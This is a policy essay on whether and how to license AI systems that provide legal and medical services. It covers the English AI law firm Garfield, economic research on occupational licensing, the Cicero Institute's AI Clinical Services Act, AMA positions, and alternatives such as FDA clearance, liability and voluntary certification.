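The SRA authorized the firm, not the software, and required it to show how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose relevant case law, because language models sometimes invent it, and it needs the client's approval before each step. The firm also had to supervise claims more closely at first. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. The SRA can discipline those solicitors as it would any others, so the risk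 of losing their careers still deters them.

Garfield, an AI-powered law firm, won its first court case in May 2026. A freelance consultant used it to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees, and the judge awarded the full sum and dismissed a counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The Law Gazette reports that the firm hired a human barrister shortly before the three-hour hearing and that the judgment is unpublished. One small case with a human advocate is weak evidence of how good the software is.

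Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, reports that Garfield's system prepared every document for the trial, including witness statements, "without any human lawyer involvement". If that is right, solicitors were responsible for documents that no lawyer had helped to prepare. This is compatible with the SRA's conditions, which make solicitors answerable for the output but don't require them to write it. Solicitors still have to supervise the work. According to Slaughter and May, an English court warned before Garfield's win that failing to supervise AI properly would probably lead to referral to the SRA.

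This arrangement is fair as long as the solicitors can control the risk. They chose to build the firm, they can add checks or stop the system, and a mistake usually costs a client no more than £10,000. It would be harder to justify for a physician whose employer told her to take responsibility for an AI system that prescribes oxycodone, because she might be unable to change the system and a mistake could kill someone.

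## Arguments for and against licensing AI systems

England authorized Garfield under its existing rules for law firms. A license for AI systems would be new, and economists have long disagreed about whether current licenses do more good than harm.

The first argument for licensing is that buyers can't judge what they are buying. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of used cars to show how this can ruin a market, and the same argument applies to medical visits. Suppose a visit to a careful practitioner is worth $120 to a patient and costs $90 to provide, while a visit to a careless one is worth $40 and costs $20. If half of practitioners are careful and patients can't tell which ones, patients will pay no more than the average value, $80. Careful practitioners can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and patients who realize this will pay only $40.

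In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland asked when a minimum standard would improve such a market. In the example, excluding careless practitioners brings back visits worth $30 more than they cost but ends visits worth $20 more than they cost. Leland concluded that standards help most where buyers care a lot about quality and better quality is cheap to provide. He also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard may well set it too high, because practitioners can charge more when there are fewer of them.

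Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), thought this was the usual result. He pointed out that practitioners ask for licensing laws more often than their customers do, and then sit on the boards that enforce them. He would have let anyone practice medicine, subject to liability for fraud and negligence.

### What licensing does to prices and quality

Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed workers, though some of that difference may reflect abilities the survey didn't measure.

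Studies of occupational licensing find higher prices more consistently than better work. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared dental examinations of new Air Force recruits from states with different licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from states with stricter rules had no better teeth, although dental work in those states cost about 11 percent more. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2024) studied an online marketplace for home services such as plumbing. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. Customers cared much more about reviews and price than about whether a worker had a license.

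Bad plumbing is usually easy to notice and rarely fatal, so that result is weak evidence about medicine. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied midwifery, which is more dangerous work, by comparing places that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that licensing reduced mothers' deaths by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives then had no formal training, so even a modest requirement could make a difference.

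Nurse practitioners are probably the closest precedent for AI, because states have gradually let them do work once reserved for physicians. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that tighter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, with no detectable effect on infant mortality. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell (2019) found that letting nurse practitioners prescribe independently improved mental health, mainly where physicians were scarce. But David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) found that in 44 veterans' emergency departments, nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer than physicians' patients and had 20 percent more preventable hospitalizations over the next month.

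These findings are compatible because a practitioner with less training can do worse than a physician and still be much better than no physician.

Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) weighed the costs and benefits of licensing occupations that only some states license. They estimated that licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the value an occupation created for workers and customers. Customers did value licensed workers more, which offset about 80 percent of the increase in prices.

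### What changes when the newcomer is a company

The 12 percent estimate probably doesn't apply to clinical AI. Every state licenses physicians, so the estimate doesn't cover medicine. Much of the cost of licensing people also comes from requiring each new worker to train, whereas a company can test an AI system once and run any number of copies. If testing and applying for a license cost $20 million, that would add $2 per visit for a company that handles 10 million visits and $200 for one that handles 100,000. A license would therefore reduce the number of companies more than the number of visits, and prices would depend on how hard the remaining companies competed.

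Patients also have difficulty judging the quality of AI systems, though the problem takes a different form. Friedman predicted that without licensing, large medical organizations would develop and protect their reputations as department stores do. A company whose AI system serves millions of patients has a similar incentive. But patients can't tell a system that makes one serious error in 1,000 visits from one that makes one in 2,000, so the safer system won't reliably earn a better reputation. Requiring companies to publish their results would let outsiders tell the two apart, and it costs less than excluding competitors.

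Licensing AI systems would bring the benefit that Anderson and colleagues found for midwives only if the license kept out dangerous systems, which an exam that nearly every leading model passes would not do. Incumbents' reasons to resist competition apply to AI most directly, since a new physician takes at most a few thousand patients from her competitors, while an AI system could take far more.

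### The Cicero Institute's bill

The most detailed American bill to license clinical AI comes from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in health technology. Version 2.0 of its AI Clinical Services Act, dated August 17, 2026, would license the company that runs a system. Whether it needs a license would depend on how independently the system works and how urgent the patient's condition is.

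| What the system does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical condition | Critical or time-sensitive condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No license | No license | No license |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | No license | No license | License if people rely on it in place of a clinician's judgment |
| Acts under supervision | License only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | License | License |
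| Acts alone | License | License | License |

Systems licensed to act, with or without supervision, could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances such as oxycodone. New companies would normally start with a provisional license for at least two years. The state could restrict them to certain counties, cap their number of patients or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions. A company would then receive a full license if its system met or exceeded human benchmarks, and it could ask for one before the two years were up if it had clearly met them.

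The limits on location and patient numbers also have a large exception. A company could ignore them if the patient consented and a physician attested to high need. Patients could qualify if they had a life-threatening illness or several chronic conditions, or lived in an area with a federally designated shortage of health professionals. More than 70 million Americans live in areas short of primary care. Limits on the system's scope would still apply, but a system with little supporting evidence could reach many very sick people. Patients without a physician might also struggle to get the attestation.

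The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide, with a 30-day extension if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license after swearing that it met the requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. That license would last 90 days or until the state decided. A system with 10,000 visits a day could handle 900,000 visits in 90 days without any official judging its evidence. Deadlines are a reasonable response to slow regulators, but a state that missed one could refund the application fee, or let the company ask a court to order a decision, instead of granting a license automatically.

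The Cicero Institute's short summary of the bill says that the provisional period lets "the Medical Board" verify safety data. The bill itself gives the decision to the director of the state's licensing division, advised by a separate nine-member board. It also bars other licensing boards from restricting lawful use of a licensed system. The governor would appoint the advisory board and could remove its members at any time. Four members would be clinicians, four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health technology, and one would represent the public.

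The director could not adopt a rule that materially restricted AI companies unless two thirds of the nine-member board agreed and there was substantial evidence of a risk to patients. Any four members could therefore block such a rule, while loosening a rule would not require such a vote.

During the provisional period, the bill would also cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering, at an amount each state would choose. Many states already limit these damages in malpractice cases against physicians. The cap would protect only companies that substantially complied with the law, and it would not cover gross negligence. Injured patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost wages. But a cap is hardest on children and retired people, who have little or no income to lose, and this one would apply when there was the least evidence that the system was safe.

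ALEC's related draft uses much of the same wording. A draft becomes official only if it passes a task force vote and ALEC's board of directors approves it, and ALEC removes failed drafts from its website. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* reports that Cicero's lobbyists have argued for the legislation before lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho. AFT is a union that represents nurses as well as teachers. No state appears to have enacted the legislation. The union expects that Montana could be next. Montana's legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so its next regular session is in 2027.

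### The case for a license

Supporters argue that device law fits general-purpose systems poorly, for the reasons Bressman and colleagues gave. The Cicero Institute adds that consumer health apps are "flooding the market with zero oversight" and that its bill would fix this. The bill would mostly fail to do so, because it would exempt apps that suggest possible diagnoses to patients with chronic or non-critical conditions.

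Opponents can also reply that the FDA is already considering more flexible ways to test generative AI. But a system that prescribes by itself needs authorization to practice medicine, which is mostly up to the states. The poor fit of device law therefore supports licensing systems that act alone much more than it supports licensing chatbots that give advice.

The shortage of clinicians is a second reason to license AI systems. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges projected that the United States would be short 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident in Maryland, told the AFT that AI would worsen the shortage, because fewer physicians would choose primary care if hospitals used AI for those visits. That is plausible over a decade or more, since students consider their job prospects when they choose a specialty. But refusing to license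 AI would not bring physicians to rural counties this year. Alexander and Schnell's results also support licensing, because independent prescribing by nurse practitioners helped most where physicians were scarce. A state could address both concerns by licensing AI for primary care in shortage areas and using some of the license fees to train or recruit physicians there.

A license can also start with a narrow scope and widen as evidence accumulates. Under Cicero's bill, a company could move from supervised to independent operation by submitting data showing that its system did at least as well as human benchmarks. But narrowing a license may be harder than widening it. Clinics that have come to depend on a system will oppose new limits, and the bill presumes that AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk supported by data. A state could partly avoid this problem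 by writing the conditions for narrowing into the original license. For example, a system might return to full supervision automatically if its serious errors exceeded one in 1,000 visits.

Uniform rules could help patients know what a license means and spare developers from preparing a different application for every buyer, but state licensing might produce 50 sets of rules. Cicero's bill addresses this by requiring a state to recognize another state's full license unless, for instance, the other state's law protects patients materially less. A company with such a license could usually skip the provisional period in the new state. That would make the rules more uniform, but it would also encourage companies to apply first in the most lenient state whose license others had to recognize.

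Both academic proposals avoid the problem by having a federal body assess the systems. States could also agree on one set of tests while deciding for themselves which systems to license. More than 40 states belong to a compact that works roughly like this for physicians, who meet shared requirements but still get a separate license from each state.

### The case against

A license may make patients trust a system more than they should. Under Cicero's bill, a company would have to tell patients that its independent system was "an Autonomous AI Provider licensed by" the state. A company that got its license because officials missed a deadline would use the same words, although it would also have to disclose that the license was provisional. In an op-ed about Utah's pilot, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote, "trust is not a feature. It is the foundation" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With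 AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) shows that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe checked little, so dubious sites had good reason to buy its seal. A competitor with somewhat stricter rules did better. The study is therefore a strong argument against licensing AI systems under requirements that are easy to meet, but not against licensing them under demanding ones.

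Critics also doubt that licensing boards have the technical skill to judge AI or the independence to judge it fairly. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people in the business it regulates is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

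The board in Cicero's bill would reduce the clinicians' influence, but it might replace one conflict of interest with another. The bill does not bar board members from having financial ties to AI companies, though a state's general ethics laws might. State medical boards' lack of skill in testing AI systems seems easier to fix. They don't write the USMLE themselves, and they could likewise rely on a national organization to test AI systems.

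Another worry is that the cost of complying would protect large companies from smaller competitors, as in the $20 million example. Cicero's bill keeps some costs low by suggesting malpractice insurance of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, along with a bond of at least $50,000. Many start-ups could afford that, but it would compensate very few patients if one flaw affected every copy of a system. No fixed amount is both low enough for every start-up and high enough to pay every patient of a large company. The requirement should grow with the number of patients, which the bill allows because companies must take the scale of their work into account. Shared tests would also help small companies by saving them the cost of developing their own.

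State licenses might also conflict with federal law. Cicero's bill includes a license for services that don't rely on FDA clearance, and compares them to tests that a laboratory designs and performs itself. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated such tests as devices, because the court considered them professional services. That ruling helps Cicero's argument somewhat. But Congress has excluded only certain kinds of health software from the definition of a device, such as some tools whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. A system that treats patients by itself would not fit that exclusion. The bill authorizes nothing that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company could hold a state license and still face FDA enforcement. Requiring FDA clearance as well as a license would remove most of this risk, but it would add a second review.

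Better tests can't answer the objection that care should stay with people. The Montana Nurses Association opposes Cicero's proposal partly for this reason. Its chief executive, Vicky Byrd, told the AFT, a union where she is also a vice president, that patients have a right to in-person care from people who know them and can be held accountable. She also worries that the proposal would give hospitals another reason not to hire enough nurses, especially in rural areas.

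Massey described a patient whose dementia had progressed further than anyone had recognized. During a visit, he realized that the man had missed several appointments and arranged to see him again within weeks. A computer could have flagged the missed appointments, but seeing how much the man had declined, and persuading him to come back, may have required someone in the room. Some patients will also want a person to care for them even if software would make fewer mistakes. That preference is as legitimate as any other, but it supports a right to choose human care more than a ban on care by software.

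Cicero's bill would require a company to tell patients of an independent system that they may seek human care at any time. It would not require anyone to provide that care, so the right would do little for patients in a county without physicians.

Two of the union's other criticisms go too far. Massey told the AFT that there didn't seem to be any accountability, but the bill would require insurance, make companies liable to their patients, and let the state discipline them. He also predicted that AI systems would extract as much money as possible from every visit. The bill would weaken the incentive to do so by making flat payments or payments for results the default, though a company that receives a flat payment might do too little for its patients.

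The union's concern about nurses' professional rules is better founded. It fears that hospitals could use the bill's anti-protectionism language to challenge safe-staffing requirements. The bill's limit on licensing boards would not apply to requirements set by statutes or health departments, as safe-staffing requirements often are. But if a nursing board required nurses to make their own assessment before following a licensed AI system, a company could argue that the rule unlawfully restricted reliance on its system.

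### The AMA's policy and the Healthy Technology Act

The AMA shares the nurses' view that AI should not replace clinicians. Delegates at its June 2026 annual meeting adopted policies describing AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA. But *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that they also wanted the association to study licensure of autonomous AI and its effect on the profession.

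In August the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that kept doctors central to patient care, according to Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Its October framework for AI agents was more open to change because it would let AI earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA*. In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

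Physicians have a financial interest in that policy, but this doesn't make their safety concerns wrong. The policy may not apply to Cicero's bill, which would create a separate kind of provider rather than make an AI system a physician. However, the AMA's broader insistence on physician oversight does conflict with the bill's most independent category.

| | Who or what would gain authority | Could AI prescribe alone? | Role of the FDA | Status in December 2026 |
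|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero and ALEC bills | A company | Yes, except controlled substances | Clearance not required for every type of license | No state appears to have enacted either |
| AMA policy | An AI system, for a defined function but not as a physician | No | Oversight in proportion to risk | Policy of a private association, without legal force |
| Healthy Technology Act | An AI system, as a practitioner under federal drug law | Yes, if a state authorizes it | Approval, clearance or authorization required | No vote in Congress |

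David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. A 2023 version expired the same way. Utah's pilots went ahead without a federal law, so its absence seems to leave companies uncertain rather than stop them completely.

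### Alternatives to a license

One alternative is to rely on FDA clearance alone. The agency already has reviewers, the power to order recalls and a system for reporting injuries, and the AMA supports oversight based on risk. A license would add little for software that only reads a scan or suggests a diagnosis to a physician, but clearance doesn't give a system authority to prescribe.

Strict federal review can also make it harder for injured patients to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Patients can more easily sue over devices that the agency cleared through a less demanding process. If a state relied on the FDA alone, patients might therefore have the fewest legal remedies for the devices the agency had examined most closely.

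A state could instead let companies offer AI care without a license but require them to carry insurance and pay for the injuries they cause. This is close to what Friedman wanted for physicians. The AMA also wants clear accountability for harm, though not as a substitute for physician oversight. Relying on liability would let useful systems reach patients quickly, but most injured patients never make a claim. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) examined hospital records in New York and found that less than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim.

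Suppose a company's AI system negligently injures 1,000 patients at a cost of $200,000 each. The total harm is $200 million, but if 2 percent of the patients recover their losses, the company pays $4 million, so it would lose money by spending $10 million to prevent the injuries. More patients might claim against an AI company than against a physician, because finding one flaw could make it possible to identify everyone it affected. A law requiring the company to notify those patients could make such claims more likely.

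Voluntary certification would let patients and hospitals choose tested systems without banning the others. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with an industry coalition on using AI. It also planned a voluntary certification program for health care organizations. Certification works best when the buyer is a hospital that can demand test results and understand them. Edelman's results suggest that it would do less for a patient choosing an app at home. It also could not authorize a system to do work that is illegal without a license.

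The remaining alternative is to keep licensing only the clinicians who use AI. This requires the least new law, and it may expand care more than advocates of autonomous systems acknowledge. A physician who spent two minutes reviewing each of a system's decisions could review 240 in an eight-hour day, many more than the number of patients she could see herself. Two minutes may be enough for a routine renewal of a blood pressure drug, but it is probably too little for a patient with kidney disease who takes several drugs. Licensing only clinicians also would not protect people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home, since no clinician is involved.
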